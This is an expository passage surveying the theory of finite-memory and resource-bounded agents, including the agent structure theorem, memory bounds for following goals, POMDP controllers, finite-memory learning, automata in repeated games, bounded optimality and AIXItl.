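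With the encoding fixed, robust performance alone implies that the policy maps infinitely many inputs to each of at least two actions. It doesn't imply that the agent has loops, because an infinite tree with a separate state for every input could compute the same policy without any. Finiteness alone guarantees a loop in every automaton that reads long inputs, including one that always goes left. Ruling out an automaton whose loops all lead to the same default action requires both assumptions.

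No finite test can establish the premise of robust performance, because a large enough table scores as well as a robust policy until the environment has more initial conditions than the table covers. But a tester can establish a minimum size for the table. If an agent outscores every constant policy by 10,000 in some environment, any table with the same score must contain rows for at least 10,000 initial conditions.

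### How little structure the theorem requires

The two-state machine in the corridor has the required loops, and it uses them to track whether a number is odd or even. It has no map, makes no predictions, does no search and stores no goal. A policy can also have the loops and perform badly. If the machine's two actions were swapped, it would have the same loops but would fall into the pit from every cell except the exit.

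Cross acknowledges that the loops are "a long way from" what would make a policy an agent. They show only that the policy exploits some pattern in its inputs, which points "vaguely in the direction of agent structure".

Altair suggested using larger classes of environments to exclude tables, and also thought that a system with agent structure might generalise to untested environments. The corridor shows that a much simpler system can generalise too, if all the environments follow one simple pattern. Cross therefore proposes adding assumptions about the environments under which a robust policy would need features that act like a world model, a search process or a representation of values. Nobody has yet identified such assumptions for this theorem.

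Cross states without proof that a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which are more powerful because they add an unlimited stack of symbols to a finite machine. The bound on tables applies unchanged because it doesn't depend on the mechanism. The argument about loops has to change, because a machine that returns to the same state may have a different stack and so may act differently from then on. A long input can instead contain two stretches that repeat together, one adding symbols to the stack and the other removing them.

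### Goals that an agent reads only once

The corridor has a single goal, so the two-state machine does not need to remember it. An agent with many possible goals must remember which one it was given if it reads the goal only at the start. A counting argument shows how much memory this takes.

A goal can specify a sequence of n actions, each of them left or right, such as "left, then right, then right". There are 2ⁿ such goals. Each has depth n, and the best possible chance of achieving it is 1, since the agent only has to take the specified actions. Richens and colleagues give a similar example, in which a maintenance robot repairs a machine through a predetermined sequence of actions, but each of those actions also has a required outcome.

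Suppose the agent has N internal states. If n is greater than log₂ N, there are more goals than states, so at least two goals must leave the agent in the same state. From then on, its actions depend only on that state, its starting place and the environment, which are the same for both goals. Any given sequence of actions is therefore equally likely under both. The two goals require different sequences, so the agent's chances of achieving them add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is no more than 1/2. The agent's failure rate δ over all goals of this kind is therefore at least 1/2.

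The argument allows both the agent's choice of actions and the environment to be random. In Nayebi's theorem on memory, the lower bound on the average failure rate approaches the same number, 1/2, as the correct bets approach certainty.

An agent with 1,000 states reaches the limit at n = 10, because there are 1,024 goals of that length. At first, it may do badly on only a few goals. From any one internal state, the probabilities of all possible action sequences add up to 1, so the agent's success probabilities across all 2ⁿ goals add up to at most N, the number of states. Its average success rate is therefore at most N/2ⁿ. For 1,000 states, this bound is about 98% with ten actions and less than 0.1% with twenty.

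On its worst goal the agent does no better than this average, so its failure rate δ is at least 1 − N/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. So no finite-state agent that reads its goal once can keep δ below a fixed bound less than 1 at every goal depth, and the world-model theorem guarantees an ever more accurate model only if there is such a bound. An ordinary computer would reach this limit only at very large goal depths, because each left-or-right action takes one bit and a gigabyte of memory can store eight billion of them.

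*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves nearly the same result for neural networks that copy strings. The result covers any model with a finite set of states and a fixed update rule, which is effectively a finite-state agent. If there are D possible symbols and the model has |S| states, its error rate on random strings of length L is greater than 1 − |S|/Dᴸ. Carrying out a spelled-out goal is the same task, with actions as the symbols.

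Jelassi and colleagues show experimentally that a network can fail well before it runs out of memory. They trained several networks to copy strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Two kinds of network with fixed-size memories, Mamba and LSTM, dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. Transformers, which can look back at the whole input, declined much more gradually. However, a fixed-size memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers has enough bits to store at least 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. The counting argument sets an upper limit on what a memory can hold, but a trained network may use much less of that capacity.

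### Reading the history before the goal

The counting argument depends on the goal coming before the history in the input. The automata in Cross's theorem reread the whole input before every action, so an encoding can also put the history first. This order greatly reduces the number of states needed for goals that spell out n actions.

The automaton needs only one thing from the history, the number of actions the agent has already taken. Suppose the goal is "left, right, right" and the agent has taken two actions. The automaton counts to two as it reads the history. It then reads the goal and counts down, to one at "left" and to zero at the first "right". The next symbol, "right", is the action the agent should take, so the automaton moves to the answer state for "right" and ignores anything that follows. It needs n states for the possible counts, from 0 to n − 1, and two answer states, for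 a total of n + 2.

For goals of 20 actions, that makes 22 states. If the goal comes first, an automaton that always acts correctly needs at least 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states, because after reading the goal it must be in a different state for each possible goal. Rereading the input doesn't help then, because the history shows only the actions the agent has taken, not the ones that remain.

The 22-state automaton needs something else to store the goal and the history and present them again before each action. The goal's 20 bits are stored outside the automaton, so the state count does not include them. The assumption that "the agent is a finite-state machine with at most 1,000 states" is therefore incomplete, because such an agent can follow these 20-action goals perfectly in one input format but not in the other. The order of the input and whether the agent can reread it are also structural assumptions.

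No single input order is best for every task. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) studied recurrent language models, which read a text once from start to finish with a fixed amount of memory. If the question comes before the document, the model can look for the one fact it needs. If the document comes first, the model would have to remember every fact to be ready for any question. They formalised this with the task of deciding whether two sets share a member, where the memory required depends on the size of the set that comes first. Giving the prompt twice raised the average score of 16 recurrent models on six tasks by 11 percentage points.

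Order can matter just as much within a single problem. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) analyses questions that break down into a tree of smaller ones, such as arithmetic expressions. A network that reads (2 + 3) × 6 in the order 2, 3, +, 6, × can replace 2 and 3 with 5 as soon as it reaches the plus sign. For a question with n parts, a recurrent network needs memory proportional to n if the parts come in a bad order, but in a good order it needs to store only about log n intermediate results at a time.

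An agent that can also write to its surroundings can escape the limits of a fixed internal memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) proves that fixed-memory models working alone cannot produce all the required outputs as tasks grow. It also proves that if such a model can interact with external tools repeatedly as it works, a simple learning algorithm with suitable training data can overcome this limit for any computationally tractable task of this kind.

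## How limited memory changes planning, learning and games

Limited memory can change which policy an agent should follow, as well as which policies it can follow. If the ideal policy requires more memory than the agent has, imitating it as closely as possible may work less well than following a different plan. This happens in planning with poor sensors, in learning from repeated evidence and in repeated games.

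### Belief states and the tiger problem

An agent that cannot observe the state of its environment can keep a list of probabilities, one for each possible state, called its belief state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an example with four cells in a row and a goal in the third. The agent observes only whether it is at the goal. Its moves go the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way 10% of the time, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. If it starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of those cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is probably at the east end and should go back west.

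The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. After taking action a and observing o, an agent with belief state b gives state s′ the probability

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state after the action, the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that updates its belief correctly can forget its history, because nothing else in the history would help it earn more reward. But there may be infinitely many belief states, so a finite-state agent cannot always keep track of them exactly.

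In the tiger problem, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

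A sound on the left cancels a sound on the right, so the belief state depends only on the lead, which is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

| Lead | Chance of choosing the right door | Expected points from opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

A lead of three is safer than a lead of two but takes longer to reach. After subtracting the penalty for listening, an agent that opens a door at a lead of two earns about 1.08 points per step, and one that waits for three earns about 0.98. Kaelbling and colleagues, who gave later rewards less weight, also found that the best policy is to open at a lead of two.

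An agent can follow this policy without calculating any probabilities by using a Moore machine with five states. It listens in three of them (no lead, one ahead on the left, one ahead on the right) and opens a door in each of the other two. Planning researchers call such a machine a finite-state controller. Kaelbling and colleagues derived this one by finding the best plan for every belief state and then grouping the belief states with the same plan.

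If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a lead of five, which takes eleven states. A five-state agent that still opened a door at a lead of two would choose correctly 78% of the time and lose about 15 points per door. It would do better to listen forever, losing 1 point per step.

Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no way to use the size of a problem to bound the size of its best controller. In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) looked for the best controller with a given number of states instead of comparing controllers with the ideal policy. Their algorithms work well in large environments, but the running time rises quickly with the size of the controller.

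### Small controllers from large networks

Another way to find a small controller is to train a neural network and then imitate it. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks, whose memory is a list of real numbers updated at every step. They then fitted a controller with a few memory states to each network's recorded choices.

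The controller's main advantage is that engineers can check it. Each pair of an environment state and a memory state becomes one state of a Markov chain, and standard software can calculate the controller's expected reward from that chain. For the networks, Hudák and colleagues had to estimate the reward from simulated runs. The table compares the networks and their three-state controllers with Saynt, a leading planner that works directly from a model of the environment. Higher scores are better.

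| Problem | Environment states | Saynt | Network | Three-state controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −48.7 |
| Network | 117,000 | −16.1 | −12.6 | −12.7 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The controllers performed almost as well as the networks and beat Saynt on the larger problems. Hudák and colleagues also tried an extraction method that merges histories with similar futures, much as Angluin's method does. Its controllers had 4 to 20 states, performed about as well or slightly worse, and took up to six times as long to check.

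However, these controllers are small only in their memory. They choose each action from the memory state and the current observation, and the evade problem has 158,000 possible observations. A three-state controller for it must therefore specify what to do for about 474,000 combinations of memory state and observation.

Three states were also not always enough. When one controller had to work in a family of environments, Hudák and colleagues sometimes found a large gap between the network and its controller. In one family, the gap grew as the network improved. The fitted model matched the original network when its memory was unrestricted, which suggests that the memory limit caused the gap.

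Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, used a similar method when the environment's probabilities were known only to within a range, and calculated each controller's worst-case performance. On a problem about avoiding aircraft collisions, controllers with up to nine states had a median worst-case cost of 103, compared with about 116 for an earlier method that optimises a controller of fixed size. The earlier method tended to do worse with nine states than with three. A nine-state controller can do everything a three-state one can by leaving six states unused, so the search must be at fault. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the additional variables lead the search into worse local optima.

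Finite memory also helps engineers calculate how much sensor error a policy can tolerate. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) find how far a sensor can drift from its specification before the expected reward falls below a chosen level. If the error can depend on the whole history, there are far too many cases to examine. They prove that it is enough to let the error depend on the controller's memory state instead, which reduces the calculation to polynomial time. Their algorithm for errors that stay the same over time, however, may need exponential time.

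### Telling two coins apart

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal prior probability, and an agent watches an endless series of tosses. If the agent can count the heads, it will eventually be almost certain which kind of coin it is. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) worked out how well an agent can tell the two apart with only m memory states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

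Let π₀ and π₁ be the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses. Each observation favours one hypothesis over the other by some likelihood ratio, and γ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. Unless one hypothesis starts out so likely that the agent should always guess it, the lowest long-run probability of error is

P* = ( 2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1 ) / ( γ^(m−1) − 1 ).

For the coin, heads have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and tails have a ratio of 0.4/0.6, so γ is 2.25. With equal priors, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)).

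An obvious way to use m states is to arrange them in a line. The agent moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, and stays put if the line ends in that direction. It guesses based on which half of the line it is in. The table compares this simple counter's error with Hellman and Cover's limit.

| Memory states | Error of the simple counter | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
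| 3 | 0.368 | 0.308 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.025 |

An agent can get close to the limit by using the same line of states but rarely leaving either end. When it sees tails in the top state or heads in the bottom state, it leaves that state with only a small probability ε.

To see why this works, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. In the long run, the agent must cross between any two neighbouring states equally often in each direction. It therefore spends 1.5 times as long in the upper of two neighbouring middle states as in the lower one. At the ends of the line, ε changes this ratio, but the two changes cancel out, so the agent spends 1.5^(m−1) times as long in the top state as in the bottom one. As ε shrinks, the agent spends less and less time in the middle states, where its evidence is weaker, and its chance of being wrong approaches 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)).

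If ε were zero, the agent would stay forever at whichever end it reached first. With five states and a start in the middle, it would be wrong 31% of the time. A smaller positive ε is always better in the long run, but zero is much worse, so no rule is best.

These rules depend on random choices. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proved that for any number of states there are problems on which every deterministic agent of that size does little better than guessing, while a two-state agent that randomises is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) showed that for each problem, a fixed number of extra bits lets a deterministic agent outperform the best randomised agent without them, however large the memory already is. So randomising can save many states, but only a negligible share of the bits in a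 large memory.

### Biases that make good use of a small memory

In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, the economist Andrea Wilson (2003) used the same mathematics to explain why people seem to process evidence badly. In her model, a person receives signals about whether H or L is true and has to make a decision at an unpredictable time. If that time is likely to be far off, the best memory is again a line of states whose ends the person rarely leaves.

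A person with this memory would seem biased. The order of the evidence matters a lot to their beliefs, though it wouldn't matter to an ideal Bayesian. In Wilson's example, two people each have four memory states, from 1 (most convinced of L) to 4 (most convinced of H). The first person starts in state 2 and the second in state 3, and both receive one signal for L and then two for H. The first moves to state 1 and most likely ignores the two signals for H. The second moves down to state 2, then up to 3 and 4. Each person ends up more convinced of what they already leaned towards, although they saw the same evidence. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment saw the same studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of their original views.

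The model shows that people could have these biases and still be making the best use of a limited memory. It is weaker evidence that people have such a memory, because other assumptions lead to the same biases. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that a small utility penalty for reading each signal makes first impressions matter too much, even with no limit on the number of states.

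The form of the bias also depends on Wilson's assumption that the decision is far off. Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, drops this assumption and uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem to study the case of two signals. If neither signal is conclusive, no finite machine can always make the same decisions as an ideal Bayesian, so some bias is unavoidable. If one signal is almost conclusive and the prior is not too extreme, the best small machine jumps straight to its lowest state after that signal and stays there, however much contrary evidence follows. In Wilson's model, by contrast, the person moves only one state at a time and always has some chance of leaving an end state.

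An agent with limited memory should be more willing to leave its extreme memory states in a changing world than in a fixed one. Halpern and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which pays nothing, and a risky one, which pays 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Good and bad times alternate at random, switching on average once every 1,000 steps. The agent doesn't see its payoffs, but after each risky action it receives one of four signals. The most favourable signal has a probability of 0.4 in good times and 0.1 in bad times, and the least favourable has a probability of 0.1 in good times and 0.4 in bad times.

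One simple proposed machine again has its states in a line. In the bottom state it takes the safe action, but occasionally moves up a state to try the risky one. In all other states it takes the risky action, moves up after the most favourable signal, moves down after the least favourable one and ignores the other two. Good and bad times are equally common, so even an agent that always knew which it was in could average only 0.5 per step. In simulations, the machine averaged more than 0.4 with five states and more than 0.15 with two. An agent that chose at random would average zero.

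Halpern and colleagues point out that this machine explores, sticks with its current action for long periods and reacts to striking signals. The model that best predicted people's choices in a contest based on similar experiments has the same features. The resemblance is qualitative, and an agent with a different kind of memory could show it too.

### Counting the rounds of a game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

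If the players meet repeatedly, they could cooperate for fear of later retaliation. But suppose both know that there will be exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both defect in it. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, leads back to the first round. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that players defect in every round of every equilibrium of this game. In experiments, however, people cooperate to some extent.

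In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Neyman (1985) showed that perfectly selfish players can cooperate if there is a limit on the complexity of their strategies. For example, a finite-state machine needs only two states to play the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Two grim players get 300 points each over 100 rounds. Either could get 301 by defecting only in the last round, but that requires a machine with enough states to count the rounds.

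Against a grim opponent, a player sees only cooperation until after its own first defection. If a machine with at most 99 states keeps cooperating, it must repeat a state within 100 rounds, and because its input has not changed, it then cycles through states in which it has already cooperated. The latest it can defect for the first time is therefore round 99, which gives it 98 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 299 points, less than the 300 it gets by always cooperating. So if both players are limited to the same number of states, anywhere from 2 to 99, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

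Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proves that players with much larger machines can also come close to full cooperation in long games. Both machines can have more states than there are rounds, as long as the limit on at least one machine's states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. A machine of this size could play grim and also count the rounds, so the players need a more complicated pattern of cooperation that uses up the states they could otherwise use for counting.

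An exponential difference in size also matters in games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. A machine with n states can repeat a randomly chosen cycle of n moves, and there are 2ⁿ such cycles, which is more than a million for n = 20. A theorem by Ben-Porath, described in Neyman's survey, shows that an opponent gains almost nothing in the long run if its size grows more slowly than exponentially with n. But if its size grows sufficiently faster than 2ⁿ, the opponent can learn to predict any machine with n states and win almost every round.

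### When every state has a cost

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studies an infinitely repeated game in which each player chooses a machine with any finite number of states. Each player wants the highest average payoff and, among machines that achieve it, prefers the one with the fewest states.

Two grim players would be in equilibrium if they had no preference for small machines. But they always cooperate with each other, so neither ever uses the state in which it punishes the other, and each can drop that state without losing any points. That leaves a machine that always cooperates, which the other player can exploit by always defecting. Rubinstein proved that permanent cooperation cannot be the outcome if each player's machine must remain the best choice at every stage of the game.

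In Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), players choose their machines once, before the game begins, so they can keep a punishment state if it has another use. Suppose each machine starts in a state where it defects, and stays there until the other player defects too. It then moves to a second state, where it cooperates, and returns to the first state if the other player defects. Two of these machines defect once and then cooperate forever.

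Neither player can do better with another machine. Defecting later on earns 4 points and then at most 1 in the next round, whereas cooperating in both rounds earns 6. Nor can either player do as well with a one-state machine, which gets nothing if it always cooperates and averages 2.5 if it always defects. But if the players can replace their machines during the game, as in Rubinstein's version, each will drop the first state as soon as it is no longer needed, and cooperation breaks down.

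The effect of scarce memory on cooperation depends greatly on whether players cannot have more memory or prefer to use less. Neyman's limit on states makes cooperation possible in a game where unlimited players would always defect, while Rubinstein's assumption that players prefer fewer states rules out permanent cooperation in a game where it would otherwise be an equilibrium.

### What the number of states leaves out

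One objection to all these results is that they depend on how one measures complexity. A cap on the number of states leaves out the size of the rules for moving between them, which is enormous for the controller in the evade problem. It also leaves out the source of randomness that a forgetful learner relies on.

*Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) studies a game between a finite-state machine and a perceptron, a simple neural network that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Each can play some strategies that the other cannot, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale of simplicity. The players can still cooperate in almost all rounds under suitable limits on both machines, which suggests that Neyman's result does not depend entirely on measuring a machine's complexity by its number of states.

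Other results are more fragile. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies players who can only repeat a fixed cycle of moves, and measures their computing power by the length of the cycle. If both play matching pennies with cycles of 100 moves, each move always meets the same move in the other cycle. Whoever is losing can then choose a new cycle that wins every round, so no pair of cycles is an equilibrium. With cycles of 100 and 101 moves, every move in one cycle meets every move in the other equally often. Only the proportion of heads then matters, and the players are close to equilibrium if each shows heads about half the time. But if they may choose shorter cycles, there is again no equilibrium.

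It is also hard to explain how a limited agent would find the best machine for its limits. Even for the tiger problem, there are about 2.4 billion deterministic Moore machines with five states, and about 10^28 with eleven. Halpern and colleagues could not work out the best machine of a given size for their changing world. According to Hudák and colleagues, no algorithm can decide in general whether some controller achieves a given expected reward if controllers can be any size and later rewards are not discounted. In the 100-round game, a player must count to 100 to work out that a machine with 99 states cannot profit from defecting.

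Wilson has a partial answer, which is a proof that someone who knew exactly how likely H was in their current memory state, and took the rest of the plan as fixed, would have no reason to depart from the best plan at that point. A forgetful person can therefore stick to the best plan, but still needs some way of finding it.

Something with more resources, such as a designer, evolution or a training process, could choose the machine instead. Hudák and colleagues found their three-state controllers by training much larger networks for about 23 minutes, and extraction took a few more minutes. If a small agent got its program this way, whether it behaves like the best machine of its size depends on how good the search was. Halpern and colleagues can assume less in their model of people, because their machine is simple enough for a person to follow and only has to do well, not be the best of its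 size.

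## Agents as programs with limited time and space

The number of internal states an agent has doesn't measure how long it takes to choose an action or how long its program is. Other models let an agent's memory grow with its history, but limit its workspace, running time or program length.

### What each stronger machine adds

Suppose a guide leads a robot through a maze, turning left or right at each junction, and then tells it to list the turns either in reverse ("back") or in their original order ("again"). There are 2ⁿ possible routes after n turns, so any finite-state agent fails at both tasks once the route is long enough.

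A pushdown automaton, which adds an unlimited stack to a finite-state machine, can obey "back". The automaton can read and remove only the top symbol on the stack. The robot puts each turn on the stack and later takes them off in reverse order. The stack also lets the robot handle subtasks nested to any depth. When the robot meets an obstacle, it can put its current task on the stack, clear the obstacle and resume the task, even if a second obstacle interrupts it while it is clearing the first.

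A single stack is not enough for "again", because the first turn is at the bottom and the robot must throw away all the others to reach it. A tape works because the machine can move along it in both directions and read or write anywhere. The tape must grow with the history, because a machine with a fixed-length tape is still a finite-state machine.

An agent has a bounded tape if its tape is never longer than some fixed multiple of the length of its history. Suppose an agent reads the text of a program, followed by any number of blank observations, and must then do the opposite of what that program would do after the same observations. No bounded-tape agent can do this for every bounded-tape program, because on reading its own text it would have to do the opposite of what it does.

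A Turing machine with an unlimited tape and enough time can implement a policy that no bounded-tape program can. After a history of length n, a bounded-tape program can be in at most cⁿ different configurations, for some number c, so if it hasn't acted within cⁿ steps, it will repeat itself forever. A Turing machine that may take 2^(n²) steps per action can run the bounded-tape program for cⁿ steps, once the history contains enough blanks, and then do the opposite.

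The same argument shows that no single time limit covers every computable policy, because a program with a sufficiently longer limit can implement a policy that no program within the shorter limit implements.

| Model | A behaviour it can produce | A behaviour it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states | alternate left and right | list a route of any length in reverse |
| Stack | list the route in reverse | list the route in its original order |
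| Tape that grows with the history | list the route in its original order | contradict every bounded-tape program |
| Turing machine with 2^(n²) steps per action | contradict every bounded-tape program | contradict every program with the same time limit |
| Any program that always acts | contradict every program with that time limit | contradict every program that always acts |

Whether a bounded tape or a time limit restricts a program more depends on how tight each limit is. A machine can write on at most one new cell per step, so a program whose running time is proportional to the length of its history can run on a bounded tape. A machine with a bounded tape is therefore at least as powerful as one with such a tight time limit.

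Stronger machines are also harder to check. Testing 1,024 sequences was enough to show whether a ten-state agent would ever take a particular action. An algorithm can still answer this question for any agent with a stack, given the agent's program, but no algorithm can answer it for every agent with a bounded tape. Such an agent could check whether its history records every step of some other program's run, from start to halt, and press a button only if it does. There is a history that would make it press the button only if the other program halts, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program halts.

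### The best program for a given machine

Real machines have to act within seconds, whatever the length of their history. Russell and Subramanian build this into their definitions. A machine M can run a finite set of programs, L_M, and the feasible policies are those that some program implements on M:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l in L_M }.

A policy is computable if some program eventually returns the right action, but it is feasible only if a program returns that action in time. Russell and Subramanian then let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M in a class of environments E. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all policies, whether or not any machine can run it. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program for its machine:

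l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E).

Such a program may act badly in some situations if acting better there would leave too little time for others. Under an older proposal, an agent should choose the best sequence of computations for each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that working out this sequence also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself.

Their main example is a machine that sorts mail. It reads the address on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable time. It can run several decision procedures in a row, and when the next letter arrives, it follows the most accurate procedure that has finished. In a small version there are three procedures:

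| Procedure | Running time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slow procedure has a 30% chance of finishing before the letter arrives, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the fast procedure and then the medium one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program does better. On a machine twice as fast, the same sequence is worth 0.375 but the slow procedure alone is worth 0.455, so the best program depends on the machine's speed.

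In a larger simulation, Russell and Subramanian gave the sorter 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is always best if the deadline is known or if every second reduces utility by the same amount.

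This result connects performance to structure. A designer can predict, without inspecting the sorter, that an optimal sorter facing random deadlines may need several procedures of increasing accuracy. But Russell and Subramanian considered only programs that are sequences of given procedures, so the result applies only to these simple structures and does not show that a sequence would beat every other kind of program.

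The restriction also makes the best program easy to find. With 40 networks there are about a trillion possible sequences, even after discarding those in an unhelpful order, but building the best sequence step by step takes only about a million updates. A designer can also learn the procedures from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best of its size, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε_q. No such shortcut exists for programs in general. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify which of them plays chess best.

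### Forgiving a constant factor of speed

Because any upgrade to the machine can change which program is strictly bounded-optimal, Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant k and in all sufficiently complex environments, its worst result on a machine k times faster is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare sorting algorithms.

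With this allowance, a single program can handle deadlines that its designer did not foresee. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. Suppose the deadline turns out to be t. The first program in the series designed for a deadline of at least t takes less than 2t, and all the programs before it together also take less than 2t. The agent therefore finishes that program in less than 4t, or by time t on a machine four times faster.

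In the mail sorter, this series contains the fast procedure twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times faster, the slow procedure finishes after 2.75 seconds. By then, the best sequence on the original machine has finished only the fast procedure.

A factor of four makes little difference to a theory of which designs are fundamentally sound, but an engineer with one machine and a deadline cannot ignore it.

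### AIXItl and the cost of trying every program

Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent with no limits on computation. It considers every environment that a program could generate, weights each one by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that one can approximate them, but can never know whether the approximation has reached the right action.

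He therefore defines AIXItl, which competes only with programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Each program must return an action together with a claim about how much reward it will earn. A program could win this contest by exaggerating, so AIXItl first goes through every possible proof up to a certain length. It keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never claim more than their expected reward under AIXI's weighting. From then on, it does the following for every action:

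1. It runs all the remaining programs, and counts the claim of any that exceeds t steps as zero.
2. It takes the action recommended by the program with the highest claim.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate of its own future reward is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates. However, AIXItl has to run about 2^l programs, so each action takes time of order t × 2^l. Suppose l is 100 bits, which is less than thirteen characters of text, and each program runs for a millionth of a second. Each action would then take about 40 quadrillion years, and each additional bit would double the time. The initial search through proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

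AIXItl takes t × 2^l steps to match programs that take t steps, so the theorem does not show that it is the best program for a machine that allows t steps per action. In the asymptotic definition, the constant k would be about 2^l, and Russell and Subramanian consider that definition useful only if k is not enormous. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) presents AIXI as a model for theoretical discussion of the limits of AI. AIXItl is useful in the same way, but not as a design that anyone could build.

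AIXItl's own program is short, because its length grows only with the logarithms of its limits. For the agent structure problem, Altair suggested capping program length to exclude lookup tables. That cap alone would still allow a short program that tries every possibility, so excluding exhaustive search also requires a time limit.

Hutter also points out that AIXItl excludes programs that act well but cannot be proven to do so. Because the selected program can change at every step, each program has to continue strategies that others started.

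### Charging for computation

Under a fixed limit, an agent's payoff doesn't depend on how much it computes, as long as it stays within the limit. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) instead lowers the payoff as the agent computes more. In its first example, a player sees a large odd number and is asked whether it is prime. The player earns $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for declining to answer.

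In classical game theory, computation is free, so the player should work out the answer however large the number is. A player who has to pay for computing should decline as soon as the work costs more than the extra dollar. Always guessing "composite" loses about $27 on average for odd numbers between 2^100 and 2^101, because about 3% of them are prime.

In Halpern and Pass's framework, each player chooses a Turing machine. The player's utility depends on everyone's actions and on the complexity of the machines, which may mean running time, memory, program length or the difficulty of switching to a new strategy. Rubinstein had already assumed that players prefer automata with fewer states. Halpern and Pass let complexity depend on the input as well as the machine, since a machine may take much longer on some inputs than on others.

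With these charges, a strategy that is best overall may not be best for any particular input. Declining is the best policy across all the numbers, but for each number one of two trivial programs, "print prime" or "print composite", would earn more, because it gives the right answer with almost no computation. The player cannot tell which program to choose without testing whether the number is prime, and the charge for that computation is too high.

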